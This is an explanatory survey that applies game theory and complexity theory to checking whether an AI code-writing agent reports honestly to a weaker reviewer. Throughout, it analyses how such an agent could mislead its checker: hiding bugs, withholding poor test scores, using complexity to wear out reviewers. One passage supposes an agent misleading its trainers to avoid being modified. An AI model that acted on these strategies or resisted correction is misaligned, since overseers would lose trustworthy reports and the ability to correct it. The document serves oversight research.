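# When an AI agent must be honest about its reasoning: results from game theory and computational complexity

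## Provers, verifiers and what a guarantee of honesty says

An AI agent can know far more about its work than the person or program that checks it, and it can sometimes gain by misleading the checker. In code review, for example, an agent submits a change of several thousand lines to a large program and explains what the change does and why it is safe. A weaker reviewer, which could not have written the code, checks what it can and accepts or rejects the change. The agent earns a reward if the reviewer accepts. Game theorists and complexity theorists have found several rules under which a weak checker can still learn the truth.

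The agent's reward depends only on acceptance, so an explanation that hides a bug earns the same reward as a true one if it leads to acceptance. Which rules would make a true explanation the agent's best choice?

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses almost the same case, except that the specification is partly in ordinary language and partly a matter of background knowledge, so nobody can simply hand the code to a formal verification tool. The reviewer needs something it can check, and asking the agent to explain itself does not settle much. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model produced its answer.

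### Two parties, two kinds of error

Computer scientists call the agent in this position a prover and its checker a verifier. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives the standard definition. The prover, which has unlimited computing power, makes a claim and argues for it. The verifier must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, but it may toss coins and keep the results secret. The two exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier need not know how the prover works or trust anything except its own coin tosses.

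Two error rates describe how well such a protocol works, the completeness error *c* and the soundness error *s*. If the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − *c*. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − *s*, whatever the prover does. Hammond and Adam-Day count a protocol as valid when *c* + *s* is less than 1, which means that the verifier got some information from the exchange. A verifier that ignores every message and accepts at random with probability *p* has a completeness error of 1 − *p* and a soundness error of *p*, which add up to exactly 1.

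Soundness must hold whatever the prover does, which is a much stronger requirement than a good score on a test set. A reviewer that judges 99% of sample changes correctly can still have a soundness error of 1 if an agent can find a bug of a kind the reviewer always misses. But the definition doesn't require anyone to be able to refute a false claim, so a rejection means only that the prover failed to prove its claim.

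### Asking again

A soundness error need not start out small, because the verifier can reduce it by repeating the protocol. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example from number theory. A quadratic residue is the remainder that some square leaves when divided by a large number *x*, and nobody knows a fast general way to tell residues from non-residues. A prover claims that *y* is a non-residue. The verifier squares a random number, secretly tosses a coin and, on tails, multiplies the square by *y*. It then sends the prover the remainder on division by *x* and asks whether this is a residue.

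If the claim is true, a residue means the coin landed heads and a non-residue means tails, so a sufficiently powerful prover always answers correctly. If the claim is false, *y* is a residue, so the two kinds of message look exactly alike and the prover can only guess. Its chance of answering every question correctly is then 1/2 for one question, 1/1,024 for ten, and 2⁻ⁿ for *n*.

The same arithmetic works in general. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, takes 1/3 as the conventional starting error and shows that a number of repetitions proportional to *k* reduces a soundness error of δ to δᵏ. The verifier can reject at the first failure if honest provers always pass; otherwise, it takes a majority vote over the repetitions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, run σ copies of an existing protocol in parallel to reach an error of 2^−σ, which multiplies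 the communication and the verifier's work by σ but adds no rounds.

The number of repetitions needed depends on how likely each question is to catch a lie. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule that a language model claims is free of conflicts. The claim breaks into *J* requirements, the organiser checks one at random, and a schedule with a single conflict passes with probability 1 − 1/*J*. With 100 requirements, the organiser needs 459 independent draws to push the chance of missing a lone conflict below 1%, which is more work than checking all 100. If ten of the requirements fail, 44 draws are enough, and 44 would still be enough for a schedule a hundred times as long with the same share of conflicts. Random questions save work only when a false claim is false in many places. Designers of interactive proofs therefore re-encode claims to spread the errors. Thaler describes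 encodings that turn two functions differing at a single input into functions that differ almost everywhere.

When a checker makes mistakes, every extra question also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose the organiser carries out each check correctly 98 times in 100. On the bounds that Zhang and colleagues prove, she now needs 45 passes instead of 44, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives all of them falls to about 40%, even if the language model answers every question well. Human fatigue makes this worse. A language model acting as the verifier may offer no guarantee at all. *Trust but Verify* (2026) concedes that a model near the limit of its ability may reject good answers and miss flawed arguments, in which case both completeness and soundness fail.

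### How powerful a liar?

Chen and colleagues call soundness statistical if it holds against provers with unlimited computing power, and computational if it holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. Under computational soundness, a convincing "proof" of a false claim may well exist, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. Thaler calls protocols that are only computationally sound "arguments" rather than "proofs", and they typically rely on cryptography.

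A code-writing agent has limited computing power, so computational soundness should be enough for it. This relies on the extra assumption that the underlying cryptographic problem is as hard as people believe and that the agent has found no shortcut. An honest prover's computing power is also limited, so recent work aims at doubly efficient protocols, in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less.

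### Lying that fails and lying that does not pay

Soundness holds whether the prover is malicious, indifferent or confused, because its definition does not refer to what the prover wants. It requires that no strategy get a false claim past the verifier except with tiny probability, which makes successful lying nearly impossible. The alternative is to leave lying possible but remove the prover's incentive to lie. This requires knowing the prover's payoffs and assuming that it acts on them, and the resulting theorem describes an equilibrium.

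The two routes can be combined by comparing the agent's average earnings from truth and from lying. Suppose the verifier rejects a true claim with probability at most *c* and accepts a false one with probability at most *s*. Suppose also that acceptance pays the agent *R*, and honest work costs it *k* more than a bluff. On average, the truth earns at least *R*(1 − *c*) − *k* and a lie earns at most *Rs*, so the truth is sure to pay better whenever *R*(1 − *c* − *s*) exceeds *k*. A valid protocol makes 1 − *c* − *s* positive, and repetition pushes it towards 1. An agent that cannot write correct code at all still loses nothing by making a false claim, so rejection must also carry a penalty.

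Equilibrium results vary in strength, and a small invented game shows how. The reviewer's employer rates it on the number of changes it merges, and checking takes effort. A false account takes the agent less work than a true one. Each cell gives the reviewer's payoff first and the agent's second.

| | Agent gives a true account | Agent gives a false account |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer skims | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |
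| Reviewer checks | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

A dominant strategy is best whatever the other player does. Skimming is dominant for the reviewer here because the reviewer gets 3 rather than 2 if the account is true, and 1 rather than 0 if it is false. Playing a dominant strategy doesn't guarantee a good result. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in UEN Pressbooks' *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, both players follow their dominant strategies and end up with $2 each, though they would have got $4 each by cooperating.

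The agent has no dominant strategy in the review game, because its best choice is to lie to a reviewer that skims and tell the truth to one that checks. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own. In this game's only Nash equilibrium, the reviewer skims and the agent lies.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and the other replies as well as it can. If the reviewer commits to checking every change, the agent's best reply is the truth, and the reviewer gets 2, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium. The reviewer can do better still by committing to check at random. An agent that faces a check with probability *p* expects 3(1 − *p*) from a lie and 2 from the truth, so checking slightly more than one change in three is enough to keep it honest, and the reviewer's average payoff rises to almost 2.67. The commitment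 must be binding, because a reviewer that expects the truth would rather skim. A program with a fixed rule can make this commitment more credibly than a tired employee can.

Another approach is to change the agent's payoffs. Suppose a later audit reliably finds false accounts and takes back 2 units of reward. Lying to a reviewer who skims is then worth 1, and telling the truth becomes the agent's dominant strategy. This is the most robust kind of result because the agent no longer has to guess what the reviewer will do, but it requires that someone can find out the truth afterwards.

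Hammond and Adam-Day prove a tighter link between soundness and equilibrium. In their game, the verifier tries to minimise its worst-case error on both true and false claims, while the prover tries to make it accept every claim, true or false. If a problem has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies forms one exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. This equivalence can fail in an earlier game by Anil and colleagues, where the prover sends a single message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day construct a case of that game in which being such an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. The equivalence also depends on worst-case error, which can't be measured directly from a finite set of test examples.

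### How much a weak checker can verify

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes, and four of them matter here. P contains the problems that a verifier can settle alone in polynomial time, with no prover. NP contains those where a prover can convince it of any true claim with one written proof, short enough to check in full, such as a list of values that makes a logical formula true. PSPACE contains everything that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and a single prover can convince a verifier that asks random questions of exactly these claims. NEXP contains claims whose written proofs may be exponentially long, and two provers who cannot talk to each other can convince a verifier of any of them. (Two provers who argue against each other, in a debate, reach PSPACE.)

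Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, which would mean that a verifier can check far more claims by asking questions. Thaler explains why the verifier needs both interaction and randomness. If it asks questions without using randomness, the prover can predict them all and write out the whole conversation in advance, so the verifier can check only what NP already allows. If it uses randomness but asks no questions, it can handle a class of problems that theorists widely believe equals NP.

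The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that when OpenAI's alignment team recruited him, it was asking whether theorems like these could let a weak but trustworthy verifier force a powerful AI to tell the truth. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he writes that the obvious difficulty is that the theorems require a mathematical statement of the claim, and nobody has one for "this AI will be nice". The code reviewer has a milder version of the same problem, because the customer has to judge whether a change does what they wanted.

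Theorists handle such questions with an oracle, a black box that answers queries but whose workings nobody can inspect. Chen and colleagues use oracles to model human judgment and large databases such as the web. The verifier may query the oracle, and a good protocol keeps the number of queries small. The classical theorems assume a fully specified computation, so they do not directly apply to computations that use an oracle.

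### Correct, sincere, or true to the reasoning

In this literature, an "honest prover" is one that follows the protocol. People usually want more from an honest agent, including several things that are easily confused. When an agent submits a code change, they may want the change to meet its specification, the agent to sincerely believe that it does, and the explanation to be a true account of how the agent arrived at the change. Each of these can hold without the others. An agent that reports a mistaken belief is wrong but isn't lying. An agent that plants what it takes to be a bug, and by luck repairs the program, is lying when it calls the code correct, even though the code is correct. Another agent might copy a patch from some other project, test it, believe in it with good reason, and then falsely claim to have derived it from scratch.

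Most of the theorems concern whether the answer is correct. Soundness depends on whether the verifier's verdict matches the truth of the claim, not on the prover's beliefs or reasoning. Zhang and colleagues welcome this property, which they call verifiability without transparency: a user can have good grounds to accept a claim while knowing nothing about how the model reached it. That may be all a reviewer of a code change wants, but it is little help to someone who needs to know whether the agent had another motive for the change. The main exception is schemes that pay forecasters for accurate probabilities, since they aim to elicit what the forecaster believes.

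The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the gap among its open problems. Its research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, treats honesty as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, although a saboteur could occasionally be correct by luck. The field has no agreed formal definition of honesty, and this matters in practice. AISI warns that when a question has no perfect answer, the current theorems on debate guarantee nothing, and the procedure could output anything. One such question, which reviewers often ask, is whether a change will still be easy to maintain in five years.

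## What talk and evidence reveal when the speaker wants to mislead

In the early 1980s, economists began to work out how much a listener can learn from a speaker who knows more and wants something different. The speaker corresponds to the prover and the listener to the verifier, except that this verifier uses no randomness and can reason without limit. The listener considers what a speaker with known motives would say in each situation and interprets the message accordingly. The results describe equilibria, so unlike soundness, they depend on the speaker's motives.

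*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this work into two groups. In models of cheap talk, the speaker can say anything without direct penalty and the listener can't check any of it. In models of verifiable disclosure, the speaker can withhold evidence but cannot lie. UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* identifies both as likely to help explain what AI models will choose to reveal as they become more strategic.

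### When words cost nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. Its usual worked example can be applied to code review. An agent knows what share of users, *m*, can safely receive its change at once. The reviewer knows only that *m* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and wants to release the change to a share of exactly *m*. The agent gains from wide use, so it wants a share of *m* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual share and the share it wants.

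The agent can't simply report *m*. Suppose *b* is 1/20 and the reviewer believes whatever number it hears. An agent whose change is fit for 40% of users then reports 45%. If the reviewer learns to subtract five points, the agent reports 50%. Any fixed correction fails in the same way, because the agent raises its report to offset it.

Vaguer messages can still be truthful. Crawford and Sobel show that in every equilibrium the speaker in effect divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself is correct.)

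Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. A reviewer that knows only the interval does best to choose its midpoint. An agent on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between their midpoints, or else agents near the boundary would misreport. Let the lower interval have length *L* and the upper one length *U*. The agent on the boundary wants a release *b* above the boundary, which is *L*/2 + *b* from the lower midpoint and *U*/2 − *b* from the upper one. These distances are equal when *U* = *L* + 4*b*.

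With *b* = 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the one below it. A range of 1 has room for three intervals, because their extra lengths add up to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, but not for four, whose extra lengths would add up to 1.2. The remaining 0.4 is divided equally among the three, which gives lengths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cuts at about 0.133 and 0.467. The reviewer releases the change to about 7%, 30% or 73% of users, depending on the message. The lowest interval is the narrowest, so the agent is most precise when it admits that its change is risky.

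A larger bias makes the intervals more unequal, and eventually fewer of them fit. At *b* = 1/4, a second interval would have to be longer than the first by the entire range, so only one fits. At this bias or any larger one, the agent's messages convey no information, and the reviewer does just as well by ignoring them.

Meaningless talk is also an equilibrium, even when *b* is small. If the reviewer ignores every message, the agent has no reason to send informative ones, and the reviewer is right to ignore uninformative messages. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the agent learned the facts. If they coordinate on it, the reviewer does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

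The reviewer's average squared error in the example is 0.083 with no communication and 0.016 with three intervals. If the reviewer let the agent set the release itself, the error would be *b*², or 0.0025. Most of the error from a small bias therefore arises because the reviewer can't take the agent's reports at face value. Even so, letting the agent decide makes sense only if the reviewer is sure the bias is small, and it may have reason to doubt that about an AI agent.

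Economists usually take the bias *b* as given. UK AISI points out that developers can change an AI model's preferences by training it in response to its past behavior. This could shrink *b*, but an agent that knows it is in training may want to avoid being modified, which would give it another reason to mislead.

The agent also loses because it lacks credibility. Its average loss is about 0.018 with three intervals, compared with 0.0025 if it could prove the value of *m*, so it would prefer to have evidence to show.

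### Why a speaker shows bad evidence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) models a speaker who can prove his claims. A seller has a box of 0 to 100 apples and knows how many it holds. He may print the exact number on the label, print something vaguer, or leave the label blank. He can't print a falsehood, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to a guarantee.

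A seller with few apples can't gain by leaving the label blank and hoping that the buyer assumes an average box. Suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and that no seller uses a label, so buyers pay for 50 apples. A seller with 51 or more then gains by printing the number. A blank label now means 50 apples or fewer, so buyers pay for 25, and sellers with 26 or more print the number too. The average of the remaining boxes drops to 12.5, so sellers with 13 or more do the same, followed by those with at least 7, 4 and 2. Buyers then pay for only half an apple when the label is blank, so a seller with one apple prints "1" and only empty boxes stay unlabelled.

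The same reasoning applies to half-truths. Buyers take a label that says "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Grossman stresses that buyers can draw this conclusion the first time they meet a seller, by reasoning from the seller's motives. Even a monopolist with a poor product therefore ends up disclosing its quality. If a seller refuses to guarantee a claim, buyers treat it as if he had said nothing.

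In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a more general version. His salesman has many pieces of data about a product and may make any true statement about them, however vague. Since the salesman could always have shown everything, whatever he says instead must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would have. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy makes estimates that are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high. The buyer therefore always ends up with the same estimate as under full disclosure.

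This proof has to rule out an equilibrium like the meaningless one in cheap talk, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman makes only empty ones. Milgrom rules it out by using sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept that requires the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, even one he did not expect.

The unravelling argument needs several premises:

- The speaker has the evidence, and the listener knows it. Milgrom's buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."
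- Nobody can fake evidence. Showing it costs the speaker nothing, and checking it costs the listener nothing.
- The listener knows which way the speaker wants to push the estimate. A seller always wants buyers to think more highly of his goods, so they can identify the worst case that fits his statement.
- The listener treats silence with suspicion.

A credulous buyer who assumes an unlabelled box is average pays for 50 apples and gets about 25, because every seller with fewer than 50 leaves the box unlabelled. A small labelling cost does less harm. If a label costs as much as five apples, boxes with up to ten apples stay unlabelled. Buyers pay for five apples, the average of those boxes, so a seller with ten would gain only the price of five apples from a label, which is what the label costs.

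### Silence with an innocent explanation

The premise that the speaker has evidence is harder to satisfy. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Of his two theories, later work has built mainly on the one in which a manager may have nothing to disclose. In this set-up, as Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) describe it, the interested party may privately observe a single piece of information. The market can't tell a manager who has no news from one who is hiding bad news.

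Suppose an agent tests a code change before review, and the test gives a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. One time in four, the test crashes and gives no score. The agent can show a score but can't prove that the test crashed, and it wants the reviewer to think as highly of the change as possible. In equilibrium, the agent hides every score below about 33. Half of the agents that show no score had a crash, and their changes would have scored 50 on average. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. The reviewer's best estimate when no score is shown is therefore about 33, so an agent with a score of 33 gains nothing by showing it, and an agent with a lower score does better by hiding it.

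The reviewer's suspicion is no longer enough to make the agent disclose its score, because some agents report nothing only because their tests crashed. Assuming the worst whenever a score is missing would be unfair to those agents and wrong on average. As crashes become rarer, the range of scores that the agent hides shrinks, but slowly. If tests crash only one time in a hundred, the agent still hides scores below about 9, which belong to the changes the reviewer most needs to hear about.

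A listener can recover some of the lost information by finding out whether the speaker has evidence, even without seeing it. In Dye's later paper *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors have some probability of learning whether a firm has received information. The higher this probability, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it. A log of completed tests that a code-writing agent cannot edit would serve the same purpose, because if the agent leaves out the score from a completed test, the listener has reason to suspect that the score was bad.

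The same pattern appears in richer models. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, study managers who face a cost of disclosure and managers who investors think may have no news. In both cases, the manager discloses only sufficiently favourable news. Guttman and colleagues note that if a manager receives several pieces of news over time, he must consider what he may learn and disclose later before deciding whether to disclose any one item.

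### Adding a rival

A second speaker may help a listener who can't rely on its own suspicion. Suppose one agent earns a reward if the reviewer merges a change, another earns one if the reviewer rejects it, and both have all the test results. If the first agent shows only the tests that passed, the second gains by showing the failures. The reviewer doesn't need to know which tests exist or think about either agent's motives.

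*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that competition among interested parties can reduce or even eliminate a listener's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication, if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The argument works if every mistake the listener might make hurts some speaker who can show the evidence against it. Two agents that both benefit from a merge don't meet this condition, even if they compete over other things. Milgrom and Roberts also find settings in which competition is enough only if the listener is also a sophisticated sceptic.

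So far, the speakers have been able to prove everything they know. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies how much a listener can infer when speakers can prove only part of what they know. For example, an agent can prove that a program has a bug by showing an input on which it fails, but no short list of successful tests proves that a large program has none. If the only agent wants its change merged, the reviewer can't rely on it to show a failing input. But suppose a rival wants the change rejected and knows of a failing input whenever one exists. The reviewer can then accept the first agent's claim that the change has no bugs unless the rival refutes it, because the rival would have shown a failing input if there were one. This works only if the speakers have conflicting preferences and know the truth, and if the truth always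 provides some evidence against a false claim. If neither agent has discovered a bug, the reviewer will accept the change with the bug in it.

Several speakers can reveal the truth even without evidence. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) considers a decision with more than one dimension. Suppose the reviewer must choose how widely to release a change and how much memory to give it. One agent wants too wide a release but has no stake in the memory budget, and another wants too much memory but doesn't care how wide the release is. The reviewer can ask each agent about the matter in which it has no stake and believe both answers.

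The method also works when each agent has a stake in both matters. If an agent wants both numbers a little too high, it still agrees with the reviewer on how to trade one off against the other, which is the direction at right angles to its bias. The reviewer lets each agent's report move the decision only along the direction on which the two of them agree. Together, the two reports determine the whole decision, however large the biases are, provided the biases don't lie along the same line.

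Battaglini's condition on the speakers' interests is therefore very different from the one in Milgrom and Roberts. The biases must point in different directions, but exactly opposite biases work badly because they lie along one line. Both agents must also know the truth and not collude, and the reviewer must know what each of them wants.

When two speakers report on a single dimension, a listener can compare their reports and punish any disagreement. This works only if both speakers observe the truth exactly, because slight errors of observation make honest speakers disagree too. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, requires equilibria to survive a broad class of beliefs about such errors. Under this requirement, full revelation is impossible, and the speakers reveal only which interval contains the truth, as in Crawford and Sobel. In Lu's analysis, the listener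 does better by consulting speakers whose biases are small and in opposite directions.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which each speaker reveals less when the listener may get information from elsewhere. The listener can then end up worse off with an extra speaker or with better information of its own. Adding a second AI agent to a review therefore does not guarantee a better verdict, even if the two agents don't collude.

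### Evidence the listener cannot digest

Grossman limited his result to evidence that is easy both to communicate and to check. In one of his examples, a doctor has contributed to the study of ulcers, but explaining this work to a patient might take the equivalent of four years of medical school. The information would help the patient choose between two doctors, but not enough to justify the effort of learning it. The doctor could easily claim instead to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but that claim is nearly impossible to verify.

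A speaker can exploit this difficulty. In the model in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, a manager must release a piece of news but can choose how informative and how complex to make it. All investors understand simple disclosures, but only sophisticated ones understand complex ones. The manager can therefore use complexity to convey more precise information or to reduce investors' understanding. Similarly, when a code-writing agent gives a long technical explanation, the details may be necessary or may be there to wear out the reviewer.

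Milgrom moves towards a limited listener by assuming that the buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts. The salesman then shows the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. The buyer learns less than he would from seeing all the facts, but he is not misled on average. However, he needs to know *N*. For example, three excellent test scores are much weaker evidence if an agent picked them from three hundred tests than if it ran only three.

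Even this buyer understands every fact he receives and immediately sees what it implies about quality. The other disclosure models with competing speakers also let the listener evaluate any evidence without effort. In code review, the evidence may be the program itself. An agent can hand over every line, and so withhold nothing in Milgrom's sense, while the reviewer still can't tell whether the program contains a bug.

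## Paying for true reports and auditing explanations

A reviewer that can't process an agent's evidence can sometimes do without it by making a single observation and paying the agent according to how well its report fits that observation. In the simplest case, a weather forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and her employer wants to learn this number. He might pay her, in dollars, the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. An honest forecast then earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but a forecast of certain rain earns 0.70, so she does better by exaggerating.

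A strictly proper scoring rule is a payment formula that removes this temptation. The forecaster's expected payment is highest when she reports her true probabilities, and any other report lowers it. The Brier rule does this by charging for the square of the error. In a version scaled to pay between 0 and 1, a forecaster who reports a probability *q* of rain receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it rains and 1 − *q*² if it stays dry. If she believes that the probability is *p*, she expects

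*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*p* − *q*)².

Her report affects only the last term, so she does best by reporting what she believes, and she loses (*p* − *q*)² on average if she reports anything else. For example, if she believes the chance of rain is 70% but forecasts certain rain, she loses 0.09 on average.

Scoring rules reward sincerity, whereas soundness does not depend on it. A forecaster expects the highest payment when she reports what she believes, even if her belief is mistaken. The argument assumes that she cares only about the payment, not about what her employer does with the forecast.

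### Rational proofs

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, noticed that the unknown probability could be the answer to a hard computing problem. Take a logical formula with *n* variables, each of which can be true or false. There are 2ⁿ ways to set the variables, called assignments, and the problem is to count how many of them make the formula true. Testing one assignment is quick, but nobody knows a fast way to count them all for every formula. The protocol has three steps:

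1. The prover reports the count, which amounts to reporting a fraction *q* of all assignments.
2. The verifier picks one assignment at random and tests it.
3. The verifier pays by the Brier rule, treating a satisfied formula as rain.

The random assignment satisfies the formula with probability *p*, the true fraction, so the prover is in the forecaster's position. Consider the formula "(*x* or *y*) and *z*", which is true for three of its eight assignments. A prover that reports three receives 39/64 if the tested assignment satisfies the formula and 55/64 if it doesn't, which averages 49/64. A prover that reports four receives 48/64 either way, so the miscount lowers its average payment by 1/64, which is (3/8 − 4/8)².

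The verifier evaluates the formula once and learns the exact count, but it never checks this count. It would also accept a false count, so the protocol has no soundness in the earlier sense. The verifier trusts the answer only because the prover can compute it and wants the payment. The prover doesn't have to guess what any other player will do, so reporting the true count is a dominant strategy.

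This trust lets a verifier settle hard problems with few messages. Azar and Micali show that a single message is enough for every problem in the class PP, which contains questions such as whether more than half of a formula's assignments satisfy it. Ordinary one-message proofs can't do this unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly large classes built on NP, collapses to a finite level, which most researchers doubt. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (Musatov and Potapov, 2023) shows that PP is exactly the class of problems that one round can settle when messages have logarithmic length. With any fixed number of rounds, rational proofs cover the counting hierarchy, whose levels come from nesting such majority questions inside one another. With polynomially many rounds they reach PSPACE, the same class as ordinary proofs with one prover. Payments therefore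 save rounds and work, but when polynomially many rounds are allowed, they don't extend the range of claims that a single prover can establish.

With several rounds, a prover might also lie in one round to earn more in the next. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the later payments. If the smallest possible lie costs the prover Δ, they multiply the payment scale by Δ/(1 + Δ) at each new round, so that all later payments add up to at most Δ. With three variables, Δ is 1/64, so the second round pays at most 1/65 as much as the first, and the third at most 1/4,225.

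### The price of a small lie

A loss of 1/64 might deter a prover, but the loss shrinks very fast as formulas grow. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ assignments, and miscounting by one costs the prover 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the largest payment. If that payment is a billion dollars, the prover loses less than 10⁻²¹ dollars. To make the loss one dollar, the verifier would need a budget of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ dollars. Almost any outside gain from lying therefore outweighs the loss, and even a miscount of one may change whether the formula appears to pass the halfway mark.

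Larger lies also reduce the payment only slightly. Suppose a code-writing agent reports the share of possible inputs that its program handles correctly, and the reviewer runs the program on one random input and pays by the Brier rule. If the true share is 90% and the agent claims 100%, it loses 1% of the maximum payment on average. The agent will lie if getting its code merged is worth more to it than this loss.

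An agent with no outside interest may still not bother to work out the answer. A prover that reports one half without looking at the formula earns exactly 3/4, whatever the truth is. In the three-variable example, honest counting earns only 1/64 more, so the prover will guess if counting costs it more than that. *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs* (Azar, 2014) therefore requires the difference in payment between a right and a wrong answer to exceed the cost of computing the right one.

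The reward gap, also called the utility gap, measures this weakness. It is the smallest expected loss from a wrong answer, divided by the largest payment. Without this division, a designer could make the gap look larger just by multiplying every payment. For exact counting, the gap is 4⁻ⁿ.

*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) compares several definitions of the gap. In a follow-up paper, Azar and Micali wanted the prover to lose a noticeable amount whenever it departs from its best strategy, meaning at least one over some polynomial in the input's length. Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald (2014) pointed out that this is too strict, since even the protocol in the follow-up paper doesn't satisfy it. They required a noticeable loss only if the prover's strategy gives the verifier a noticeable chance of getting a wrong answer. They applied this definition to rational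 arguments, in which the prover has limited computing power. Chen, McCauley and Singh require the prover to lose at least a fixed minimum whenever its strategy misreports the yes-or-no answer. The prover may then lose very little by deviating, as long as the verifier still gets the right answer. Any protocol that meets their condition also meets Guo and colleagues' condition, but the reverse doesn't hold.

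### What a verifier can learn on a realistic budget

Azar concludes that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, rational proofs for exact counting problems need an exponential budget, whatever the payment formula. He then works out what a verifier can learn if its budget grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and every lie costs the prover at least $1,000.

Some of these problems are still hard. For example, a verifier may want to know the size of the largest group of people in a social network who all know one another. It asks the agent to name such a group, checks that the members all know one another, and pays $1,000 for each member. If the largest group has 12 members, an agent that names a smaller one earns at least $1,000 less. The verifier can therefore conclude that no group of 13 exists, without a proof from the agent.

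Azar finds that in one-round proofs on such a budget, a verifier running in logarithmic time can settle exactly the problems that a polynomial-time machine could solve by asking an NP oracle one batch of questions. This verifier reads only a tiny part of the prover's message. If the verifier may use polynomial time, the same result holds with an oracle for MA, a version of NP in which the checking is randomised. Rational arguments also let a verifier avoid reading the whole input. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro try to bring them closer to real applications in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*.

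With several provers, the gap can be large even for much harder problems. In Chen, McCauley and Singh's model, the provers share one payment and can agree on a plan beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions begin. The simplest protocol in this model handles any claim in NEXP. The provers first answer yes or no. If they answer no, the verifier pays them 1/2 and stops. If they answer yes, the verifier runs an ordinary two-prover proof and pays them 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 if it fails.

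Suppose the ordinary proof always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/3. If the claim is true, answering yes earns 1 and answering no earns 1/2. If it is false, answering yes earns at most 1/3 on average, so the provers do better to answer no, which still earns 1/2. A wrong answer lowers the expected payment by at least 1/6, however long the input is. The payment for "no" makes a negative answer informative, unlike a rejection in an ordinary proof. The same construction turns any ordinary interactive proof into a rational one, with a reward gap proportional to the difference between its acceptance rates for true and false claims.

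Chen, McCauley and Singh determine exactly how the range of problems the provers can settle grows as the required gap shrinks. With a constant gap, the provers can settle whatever a polynomial-time machine could solve with a fixed number of questions to a NEXP oracle, all chosen in advance. If the gap may shrink polynomially, the machine may ask polynomially many such questions. If it may shrink exponentially, the provers can settle whatever an exponential-time machine could solve with questions to an NP oracle, again chosen in advance. Two provers and three rounds are enough in every case. Chen, McCauley and Singh also use the Brier rule to build a more efficient protocol for NEXP, but its gap is exponentially small, and they leave open whether any protocol can combine that efficiency with a large gap.

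### Random audits

The payments described so far depend on evidence that may only weakly indicate whether a particular report was true. A verifier that can spend resources to determine whether a report is true can use a simpler scheme, in which it investigates a random fraction *a* of reports and penalises any it finds to be false.

Let *g* be what the agent gains over telling the truth when a lie goes undetected, and let *F* be what it loses relative to the truth when an audit exposes the lie. If audits never make mistakes, a lie earns (1 − *a*)*g* − *aF* more than the truth on average, which is negative when *a* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *F*). With *g* = 1 and *F* = 9, the verifier must audit more than one report in ten. In the earlier review game, *g* was 1 and *F* was 2, so the threshold was one in three.

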